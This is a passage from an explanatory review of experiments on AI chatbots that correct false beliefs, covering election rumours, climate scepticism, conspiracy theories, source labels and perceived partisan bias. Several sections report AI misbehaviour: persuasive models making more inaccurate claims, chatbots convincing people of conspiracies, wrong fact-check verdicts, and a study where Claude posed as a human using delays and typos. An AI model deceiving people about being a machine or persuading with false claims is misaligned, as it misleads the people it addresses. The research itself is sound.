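This closely fits the pattern of parallel updating. Republicans' and Democrats' ratings each fell by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the two groups remained about 45 points apart. The equal effects do not quite show that the two parties were equally persuadable, because Democrats' ratings had much less room to fall.

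The warning helped partly by stopping people from being misled. After reading the articles, the comparison group agreed with the rumours slightly more than before (up 0.19), while the warned group agreed slightly less (down 0.13). The warning also lowered belief by 0.48 in the rumours it had not covered. That effect may have been larger because participants had not just read articles promoting those rumours.

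The researchers interviewed 4,385 of the participants again the week after the election. The overall effect was still 0.20, although the separate estimates for Democrats and Republicans were no longer statistically significant.

The AI's warnings also made people slightly more confident that the national vote would be accurate, by 0.16 points out of 10 overall and 0.25 among Republicans. Trump's win then raised Republicans' confidence relative to Democrats' by roughly a full point, several times the effect of the warnings. People on the winning side usually become more confident in an election. After the result, the difference between warned and unwarned people was no longer detectable.

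Linegar and colleagues found no clear difference between the chatbot and the article, but only 624 people were in the article condition, so they could have missed a modest difference. Their chatbot also followed a script built from the same articles, so it had less freedom than the AI in the debunking dialogues to respond to each person's own reasons.

### Climate scepticism

Kahan found that people's values matter most on issues such as climate change, so his account predicts that corrections should work poorly there. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments published in 2025 which found that they can work, at least briefly. In Czarnek and colleagues' experiment, talking to ChatGPT reduced people's specific reservations about climate change, and about 36 percent of the effect remained after a month.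 In Hornsey and colleagues' experiment, it reduced climate scepticism in general, but the effect disappeared within two weeks.

Some experiments compare the AI dialogue with a chat about something else, while others compare it with a press release about a climate science report. The second comparison is more demanding because people who read the press release also get a correction, so the experiment measures only what the dialogue adds.

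People may also change their views without enjoying the conversation. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes a study in which people who were more sceptical about human-caused climate change were disappointed with the chatbot but became more supportive of the scientific consensus. This disappointment could make it even harder to persuade committed believers to talk to a debunking chatbot.

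Remshard and colleagues' experiment shows that effects can be small even when neither party benefits from the mistake. They recruited 1,201 Americans who were already worried about climate change, many of whom misjudge which personal actions reduce emissions most. A chatbot with climate data and instructions to personalise its advice helped them rank the actions more accurately than people who got no help (d = 0.23). The chatbot did not do significantly better than a web search. Ranking actions is a different task from judging whether a claim is true, but the result suggests that partisanship may not explain every small effect.

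### Comparison with older conspiracy theories

The next table shows the main effects on a common scale from 0 to 100. In every row except the last, the comparison group talked with an AI about an unrelated topic.

| Belief | Participants | Drop in belief |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory of the person's choice (2024 experiments) | Believers from any party | 12 to 17 |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Believers from any party | 13 |
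| Theory about the Kirk killing | Believers and borderline cases from any party | 7.5 |
| Theory about the Trump shooting | Believers and borderline cases from any party | 7 |
| Own claim about fraud in 2020 | Republicans who endorsed fraud claims | 4.4 |
| Fraud changed the 2020 result | Republicans who endorsed fraud claims | 3.6 |
| Election rumours, with a warning in advance | Registered voters, whatever they believed | 3.2 |

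The more partisan beliefs are lower in the table, but the experiments differ in many other ways. The last row includes people who never believed the rumours. The experiments on the two shootings used different models from the 2024 experiments, and less was known about the events they covered.

The 2024 experiments found an effect of 10.6 points on theories about fraud in the 2020 election, while Hopkins and colleagues found 4.4 points. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time. Both studies tested election-fraud claims that participants had stated themselves, so the topic can't explain the gap, but differences between the participants might. Everyone in Hopkins and colleagues' study was a Republican, which may have made them more resistant. They also came from a panel with less attentive respondents. If a third of them hardly read the model's replies, an effect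 of 6.6 points among the rest would average out to 4.4 across the whole sample.

The fairest way to estimate how much partisanship weakens a correction is to compare topics within one experiment. In the 2024 experiments, the effects on theories about the election and COVID-19 were only a little below the overall averages. This suggests that a partisan topic reduces the effect of a dialogue by a few points at most, though the estimates for single topics are imprecise.

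We can learn little about strong partisans from most of these experiments. Hopkins and colleagues come closest to studying them, because they recruited Republicans who believed a claim about fraud that suits their party. But their die-hards are people with firm beliefs about fraud, who are not necessarily the most loyal Republicans. Linegar and colleagues report results for each party but don't distinguish strong supporters from weak ones. The second experiment in *Just the facts* had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but each person chose their own conspiracy theory, so the average effect is for conspiracy believers in general.

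There is also no equivalent study of Democrats. Such a study could test corrections of the claim, mentioned earlier, that Russia tampered with vote tallies in 2016. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the small effects on Republicans are specific to Republicans, specific to claims about election fraud, or typical of claims that suit people's politics.

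## What in the conversation changes minds

A debunking dialogue differs from an ordinary fact-check in several ways. It presents evidence that addresses one person's reasons for a belief, the person can reply, the tone is usually calm, and the speaker is a machine. Experiments that change one of these features at a time suggest that the evidence accounts for most of the change in belief. The back-and-forth probably adds something, and giving the model personal data about the believer adds very little. People seem no more willing to listen to an AI than to a person, and some are less willing.

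### Conversations without evidence

*Just the facts* assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a debunking dialogue with GPT-4. In some versions, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others, the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, or kept its answers concise. All of these versions still reduced belief. The dialogue had no detectable effect when the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

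The 2024 experiments left open whether a model can weaken a conspiracy belief without being told to persuade. The version that only gave people information suggests that it can.

The version without evidence reduces the worry about demand effects. It kept up the pressure on people to concede, unlike the one-message warning in the study of antisemitic theories, but they did not change their minds. If participants mainly wanted to please the researchers, this version should have worked too.

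Each version had only about 160 people, if the groups were equal. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of about 17 points, as in a later experiment on COVID-19 theories, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The successful versions may therefore have differed by a few points, and persuasion without evidence may have had a small effect.

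Other experiments found that chatbots are less persuasive without evidence. As described earlier, a model that merely told Republicans their fraud claim was false did not reduce their confidence in it. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes experiments led by Hause Lin in which chatbots argued for political candidates. The chatbots lost more than half of their influence when they could not use facts and evidence. They may have kept some influence because a preference for a candidate depends on more than facts.

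The chatbot in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* is a partial exception. It prompts people to reflect, but its questions may remind them of counterevidence they already know.

### Personal data about the believer

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions rather than false beliefs. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults of assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

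Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the arguments added an average of 0.43 points (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the methods they tried added more than 1 point in any experiment. The simplest method was to give the model the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it. Another was to train models on conversations labelled with such information and with details like age, gender and party. A third used the same data in a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies for persuasiveness, to choose which reply to send.

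*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant benefit from having GPT-4 adapt a message to an American reader's demographics and politics. The values-tailored dialogue about the 2020 election, described earlier, did no better than the one based on facts.

These results are consistent with the idea that debunking dialogues work by answering each believer's own reasons. Knowing that someone is a 56-year-old Republican is much less useful than knowing that they distrust a particular ballot drop box. In the British experiments, the models without personal data could also read and answer whatever participants typed, so the comparison measured the value of having extra information at the start.

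A model can guess most people's reasons for opposing a tax rise more easily than it can guess why someone believes in the Great Replacement, because believers' reasons vary so much. Answering the reasons a person gives could therefore matter more for such beliefs than for ordinary policy opinions.

### A conversation compared with a single message

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the conversations were more persuasive than the messages.

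It is weaker evidence that the exchange itself helped. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for a model to make many more points than fit in 200 words. A longer message might have narrowed the gap.

Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with nearly 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of these ways:

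- It wrote a single generic message.
- It wrote a single message adapted to the person's background.
- It argued directly with the person over six turns.
- It held a six-turn motivational interview, asking questions to help people find their own reasons to change, without introducing new arguments.

Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 points relative to those of people who read or chatted about board games. The generic message did about as well as the adapted message and the direct argument. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on views about immigration. Argyle and colleagues had expected the generic message to do worst and the interview to do best.

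The British and American results conflict less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than static messages. The same proportional gain on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed such a gain.

The two teams also compared different things. Argyle and colleagues summarised each AI text in one sentence and found that the core arguments were largely the same in all conditions, so their experiments come closer to testing what conversation adds when the content stays the same. In the British experiments, the conversation could also supply more content. If people are persuaded mostly by information, conversation should help more there, and it did.

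How familiar people are with an issue may matter too. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration many times, while the British experiments covered hundreds of issues, many of them probably less familiar. In Lin's experiments, a conversation moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points, but raised support for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by nearly 15 points among people who had been sceptical of it. Sceptics have more room to move than the average voter, so the issue may not explain the whole difference.

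Both teams measured opinions, which may respond differently from beliefs about facts. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens with the view that there is too much immigration. Crime statistics can contradict the claim about crime, but a person might accept them and still want less immigration because of concerns about culture or fairness. Argyle and colleagues asked for opinions on matters such as border spending and the number of immigrants, so they could have missed a change in factual beliefs.

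Their result is therefore a poor guide to whether a single message would correct a false belief as well as a conversation does. The debunking dialogues about the two recent shootings did better than a fact list, but every reader got the same list, so the advantage could have come from the back-and-forth or from answers tailored to each person's theory. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some believers one long reply to their stated reasons, with no chance to respond.

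### Whether it helps that the speaker is a machine

People might find it easier to admit a mistake to an AI, or might see it as less biased than a human opponent. To test this, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had all 955 participants talk to GPT-4o, but told some they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a more human style.

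Neither change made a significant difference. Confidence fell by about 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory and 5 points among those who discussed another unsupported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The experiment had no group without a debunking dialogue, so ordinary drift may explain some of these drops, but it should affect both labels equally.

The comparison between the labels is fairly precise. Its margin of error is probably about 2.4 points, which is what Boissin and colleagues report for the difference between the two kinds of belief. However, not everyone in the expert group believed they were talking to a human. In their comments afterward, 45 percent clearly described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also quit in the expert group (47.5 percent, compared with 42.7 percent), but the result was the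 same when the researchers assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 British and American adults who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the theory with some of them as an AI. It discussed the theory with others while posing as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, using delays and occasional spelling mistakes. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department.

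Confidence fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group when the source was presented as an AI, and by 13.8 points more when it was presented as human. The difference between the two labels was 5.9 points (95 percent interval 2.6 to 9.2). Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would work better. They suggest that people prefer to hear about health from humans, or had become more wary of chatbots since the earlier study.

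Another possible reason is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, nearly a third of the human-label group, who doubted that they were talking to a human. These may have been the most sceptical participants, and the study did not exclude similar people from the AI group. Including the 87 would cut the human label's advantage to about 4 points if the dialogue had moved them as much as it moved the AI group, and to about 1.4 points if it had not moved them at all. The true advantage is therefore probably smaller than the published one.

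*Artificial Influence?*, a preprint, reports Goel's own experiment with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. They all talked to GPT-4o, which was presented as ChatGPT, an expert or another survey respondent. Participants became less certain of their beliefs under all three labels. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the survey-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not.

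Goel's experiment also partly fills the gap in research on Democrats. Goel reports that certainty fell for all the false beliefs that suited Democrats and for most of those that suited Republicans. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

The label may matter even less for policy arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy proposals and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an AI label, a human label and no label.

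None of these experiments found that an AI label made persuasion more effective, so special trust in machines is unlikely to explain the success of debunking dialogues. Boissin and colleagues think a human expert who presented the same facts as calmly would do equally well, but that few people could produce so many relevant facts so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this. It found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

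### More claims and less accuracy

If evidence changes minds, a model that gives more of it should be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by randomly giving models one of eight instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others suggested storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's values), or deep canvassing (listening sympathetically and using personal stories). The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points versus 8.3 for the basic one. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

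The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive (a correlation of 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other effects of the instructions may partly explain the result. For example, a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or choose more relevant arguments.

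One of their results suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. Using a reward model to choose replies made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain. The reward model must have improved something else, perhaps the choice of claims.

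This also helps explain why concise answers still worked in *Just the facts*. If a concise model made five fewer claims, the effect would shrink by only 1.5 points according to the British estimate, too little for that experiment to detect.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search rate the models' claims, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). Overall, it judged 81 percent of the claims accurate. The next table shows how the instruction to use facts changed the share of accurate claims for the most persuasive models.

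| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or about seven, would be inaccurate. The average system made fewer than six claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

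The inaccurate claims were probably a side effect of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing the models' persuasiveness.

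A model can be both accurate and persuasive, but people do not seem to resist it much when it gets facts wrong. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same kind of dialogue can also spread false beliefs.

The British figures do not show that debunking dialogues are as inaccurate. Nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's checked claims in the 2024 experiments were true. That model was mostly arguing against false theories, so accurate evidence was easy to find, whereas the British models had to defend whichever political position the researchers assigned. Still, a developer who trained a debunking chatbot only to change as many minds as possible might make it less accurate too.

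### How secure the explanation is

In the strongest randomised evidence on false beliefs, dialogues without counterevidence had no detectable effect. Randomised experiments on political opinions also show that a model persuades more when told to use facts and slightly more when given personal data, and that a conversation can persuade more than a short message. They do not show how much of the conversation's advantage comes from the exchange itself. The effect of labelling the source as human is less certain, because randomised experiments had conflicting results and the largest estimate depends on which participants the researchers excluded.

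Explanations of why the evidence works rely more on correlations. *Just the facts* analysed the model's strategies and found that only reasoning-based tactics significantly accounted for the change in belief. But the model chose its tactics in response to each person. Someone who cites a specific voting machine invites a detailed argument, and may also be more willing to change their mind than someone who says that everybody knows the election was rigged.

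It is also unclear whether perceived neutrality changes minds. Participants in Ballot and colleagues' experiment rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the human label's advantage. But they gave those ratings after the conversation, so people who had already changed their minds may have rated the speaker as more neutral for that reason.

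*Just the facts* also found larger effects among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Researchers can't randomly assign this trait, and open-minded people may differ from others in education or in how much they care about the theory.

Participants who felt persuaded by the AI overwhelmingly attributed this to its rational, evidence-focused approach. People don't always know what changed their minds, and most would rather credit good evidence than a friendly tone. But their answers are more believable because dialogues without counterevidence had no detectable effect.

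## Whether it matters that the assistant seems partisan

People often dismiss an unwelcome fact by saying it comes from the other side. Few participants in the experiments described so far had much reason to say this about a chatbot, but politicians and activists have begun to give people reasons. Donald Trump calls AI models "woke" and has signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while some left-wing organisers want people to cancel ChatGPT. In one experiment, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it about a quarter less persuasive. But when other researchers built chatbots that actually leaned left or right, people mostly accepted the chatbots' fact-checks regardless of which way the chatbots leaned.

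### A warning before the conversation

Ballot and colleagues' participants were more persuaded by a speaker they considered neutral, but they rated its neutrality only after the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, instead varied how biased the chatbot seemed beforehand. They surveyed Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 about six economic topics. For each topic, participants chose between two opposing statements and rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. One statement in each pair was a view that mainstream academic economists reject:

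- The government should cut spending in hard times, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job that an immigrant takes is one less for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Of the people surveyed, 93 percent agreed at least moderately with one or more of these. The final sample of 2,144 people each discussed one such view with ChatGPT (the GPT-4.1 model) for three rounds. The model had instructions to win them over to the economists' position without making up evidence. Just before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

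- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- The neutral notice said that AI companies try to reduce bias but that no system is perfectly neutral.
- The light warning said that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of material from the other side and might be subtly biased against the person's own side.
- The strong warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the opposing party.

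| Screen | Average drop in agreement (0 to 4 scale) | Persuasion lost, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35) |
| Strong warning | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40) |

The neutral notice made no detectable difference, so a general reminder that AI can be biased seems to do little harm. People did react when the AI was described as biased against their own party.

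The strong warning also reduced the share of people who gave up their view completely, from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. This accounts for most of the warning's effect, rather than everyone moving a little less. Everyone had started with a rating of at least 2, so giving up the view meant a drop of at least 2 points. If the people who gave it up started from similar ratings in both groups, the 12.3-percentage-point reduction in their share explains at least 0.25 points of the 0.34-point difference (0.123 × 2 ≈ 0.25).

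Every group talked to ChatGPT, so the 1.20-point drop is a before-and-after change rather than a treatment effect, and it includes the usual drift of high ratings toward the average. That drift should be about the same with and without a warning, so it does not bias the 0.34-point difference, but it does affect the percentage. If drift accounted for 0.2 points of each drop, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with the strong warning, a reduction of 34 percent rather than 28.

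In this experiment, "misconception" means disagreement with mainstream economists. Evidence can contradict the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, but the claim about household budgets includes a recommendation about what the government should do, and whether a trade deficit is "bad" depends partly on whose jobs and prices matter most to the reader. So the experiment shows that a warning makes it harder to persuade people of an expert view, but it is less direct evidence about false beliefs, such as the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election.

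### Distrust or defensiveness

People who saw the strong warning engaged more with the assistant, writing and arguing more. To measure how much people argued, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a GPT-5 model read pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative. They then turned these choices into a score for each person. A similar comparison found little sign that warned people were more dismissive.

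DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. On this view, the warning turned a talk about economics into a contest between parties, and people defended their side. But someone who only wants the truth should also question a source more closely after hearing that it is biased, and the researchers' definition of "argumentative" included demanding justification.

Some other results favour distrust as the explanation. If people were protecting their standing in a party, the warning should have reduced persuasion most among strong partisans and for misconceptions that suited their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significantly larger effect among strong partisans or people very hostile to the other party, and the warning reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception suited the person's party. These comparisons split the sample into smaller groups, so they could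 have missed modest differences.

The warning's effect also didn't depend on how much people had trusted AI beforehand, although trust in AI did predict how much people changed their beliefs in the 2024 conspiracy experiments. Afterwards, people who had seen the strong warning were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). A warning like this could therefore lead fewer people to get corrections from AI, as well as making those corrections less persuasive.

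### Chatbots that lean left or right

People can be warned that a chatbot is biased even when its answers show no bias. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) instead built one chatbot to give left-leaning answers and another to give right-leaning ones. Both used GPT-5.1 with a live web search. The left bot could search only left-leaning news sites and was instructed to express left-leaning principles. The right bot was set up the same way with right-leaning sites and principles. Both began each answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

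The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then asked one of two bots about each headline and rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used one bot for four headlines and the other for the rest, in random order. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight. He and colleagues showed people examples of the outlets that each bot would use, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and marked sources in the answers with blue or red badges, but never described the bots as liberal or conservative.

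When the bot's verdict was correct, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 and 0.85. Neither study had a group that rated the headlines twice without using a bot. But people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so ordinary drift toward the average would have narrowed the gap in trust between true and false headlines, and the gap widened.

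To see whether the bot's politics mattered, He and colleagues modelled each change in trust like this:

change in trust = effect of the verdict + a × (bot distance) + b × (headline distance) + c × (bot distance × headline distance)

Bot distance is the gap between a person's own politics and the politics they thought the bot had, both on seven-point scales. A slightly liberal person who considered the bot moderate would have a bot distance of 1. Headline distance is the gap between the person's politics and the headline's. A separate sample had rated each headline's politics by how good the headline would be for each party if true. The last term allows the bot's politics to matter more for some headlines than for others.

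For true headlines in the first study, a was 0.099 and c was −0.051. Each extra step of distance between person and bot therefore changed the movement in trust by 0.099 − 0.051 × (headline distance):

| Headline distance | Effect of one more step of bot distance |
|---|---|
| 0 (headline matches the person's politics) | +0.10 |
| 2 | about 0 |
| 4 | −0.11 |

A true headline that favoured the other side gained less trust if the bot also seemed to be on the other side. At a headline distance of 4, a bot three steps further from the person's politics would have raised trust by about 0.3 points less. For headlines close to a person's politics, a direct comparison found no significant difference, although the positive figure in the first row would make sense if people were impressed when an opponent's bot confirmed good news for their own side. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics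 made no significant difference.

People were asked what they thought the bot's politics were only at the end of the study, so its verdicts may have influenced their answers. It is safer to compare the bots by the politics the researchers gave them. People's trust in true headlines rose more when the bot was on their own side, but the difference was small (a Cliff's delta of 0.11). Cliff's delta is the chance that a random result from one group is higher than a random result from the other, minus the chance that it is lower.

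He et al. also say that false headlines in the second study lost less trust when they suited the reader's politics. That would match the usual pattern for such claims, but the coefficient they print for headline distance (0.157) has the opposite sign, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Wrong verdicts

The left bot correctly labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines and the right bot 80 to 86 percent. Both were slightly more accurate on false headlines. But people also followed the bots when the labels were wrong.

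| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. People were somewhat less swayed when a bot called a false headline true, perhaps because many of those headlines seemed implausible. The bots probably made more mistakes on confusing stories, so the sizes of these changes are only a rough guide to how much errors affect trust in general. "Unverifiable" verdicts usually lowered trust too, though in the second study they slightly raised trust in true headlines.

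The errors matter for the question of partisanship because people chose their own bots in the second study. Of the liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left bot, as did 75.4 percent of the moderates, while 64.2 percent of the conservatives chose the right bot. Conservatives therefore more often ended up with the less accurate bot. Suppose a bot labels 90 percent of true headlines correctly and calls the rest false. With the first study's averages, it would change trust in true headlines by

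0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ +0.74 points.

Lowering accuracy by ten points, to 80 percent, reduces the gain by about a quarter, to about 0.55 points. The strong warning in the economics experiment reduced the benefit by roughly the same share. A person who picks a friendly but less accurate assistant could therefore lose as much of the benefit as one who distrusts a hostile assistant.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

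DiGiuseppe and Robison report a loss of 28 percent and He and colleagues call their difference negligible, but the two results are closer than those descriptions suggest. If the changes in trust were normally distributed, He and colleagues' Cliff's delta of 0.11 would equal a Cohen's d of about 0.2, close to the strong warning's effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The studies do differ on false headlines, where the bot's politics had no detectable effect.

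One likely reason is how people learned about the bias. The warning told readers outright that ChatGPT might be biased against their side, and the strong version named OpenAI's chief executive and described his donations. He and colleagues left people to work out the bot's leaning from a list of outlets. Most did so correctly, but not everyone saw much difference between the two bots, and both often cited the same fact-checking sites. A conservative might distrust *The Guardian* and still accept a verdict that linked to the original document.

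The kind of belief also differed. The economics experiment dealt with general opinions people had already endorsed, while the headlines were recent and many readers may never have seen them. Distrust reduces a correction's effect more when someone already holds a firm view. Suppose a trusted source divides the odds of a claim by 4 and a distrusted source by only 2.

| Belief beforehand | After trusted source | After distrusted source | Share of the effect lost |
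|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 33 percent | 44% |
| 90 percent | 69 percent | 82 percent | 61% |

The people in both rows distrust the source equally, but it loses a larger share of its influence over the one who was already sure. These figures are invented and show a larger loss than either experiment found, but the same pattern would make a partisan chatbot look less harmful in a study of unfamiliar headlines.

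Being able to choose a bot explains less of the difference in results. Everyone in the economics experiment had to talk to ChatGPT, whereas people in the second headline study could choose their bot. Most picked one on their own side, so that study could hardly detect the effect of an opposing bot. But the first headline study assigned both bots to everyone and still found only a weak effect. Choice matters more outside experiments, where someone who has heard that an assistant is biased can use another.

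Researchers could settle much of this by showing people DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning before they use the headline bots. If trust in false headlines then fell less, the accusation would be the explanation. If the warning made no difference, the type of belief would be a better explanation.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

On the social network X, people can check whether a post is true by tagging either Grok or Perplexity in a public reply. Grok comes from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Musk has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" AI. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025, which made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots.

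Grok's users were more often Republicans and Perplexity's more often Democrats. Rand reported on Bluesky that Republicans were 59 percent more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16 percent more likely to use Perplexity. A revised version from September 2026, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*, covers about 1.56 million requests and reports the same split.

Republicans who chose Grok did not always get answers that favored their side. Users from both parties more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated those posts inaccurate. Still, the choice of bot could change the answer. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated it true and the other false. Neither bot was especially reliable. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity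 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. In the revised version's larger sample of 188 posts, Grok 3 did almost as well as the humans (57.9 against 59.3 percent).

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The AI fact-checks moved beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers revealed which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. This difference helps reconcile the two experiments described earlier. The bots in He and colleagues' experiment were new to everyone, so people had little besides the answers to judge them by. Grok's name, by contrast, seems to suggest partisanship even without a researcher's warning.

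The field data show who asks for fact-checks, but not whether the answers change anyone's mind. Some requests are insincere, made to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren had an AI model classify nearly 48,000 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and it judged 24.4 percent to be rhetorical or to contain no question. A bot's party image may help someone trying to win an argument, since a verdict against a Republican is more embarrassing coming from Grok.

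Wack and Warren also found that, of the questioned posts Grok called either true or false, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. These are Grok's own verdicts, but another AI model agreed with about four in five of them in a sample. So an assistant's reputation affects more than whether people give up false beliefs, because someone who distrusts it may also keep doubting a true report that it has confirmed.

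### How each party sees the main assistants

Americans of both parties tend to think AI models lean left. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured this in *Measuring Perceived Slant* (2025) by showing 10,007 people pairs of answers to 30 political questions. The answers came from 24 models, and people did not know which model wrote each answer. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most models. In May 2025, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) listed Google's Gemini models as seeming the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans.

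Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that by late summer 2025, people who weren't shown the models' names rated Grok's answers the most left-wing. Republicans on X were favouring Grok in the same months, so they can't have been relying on its political answers alone, at least as those raters judged them. Its owner and reputation probably mattered more.

Those ratings are more than a year old, and newer tests rate the models' answers directly instead of asking the public. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* test from June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent, Grok 4.3 in 40 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 percent. The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does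 ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found that ChatGPT usually gives both sides when people ask more naturally.

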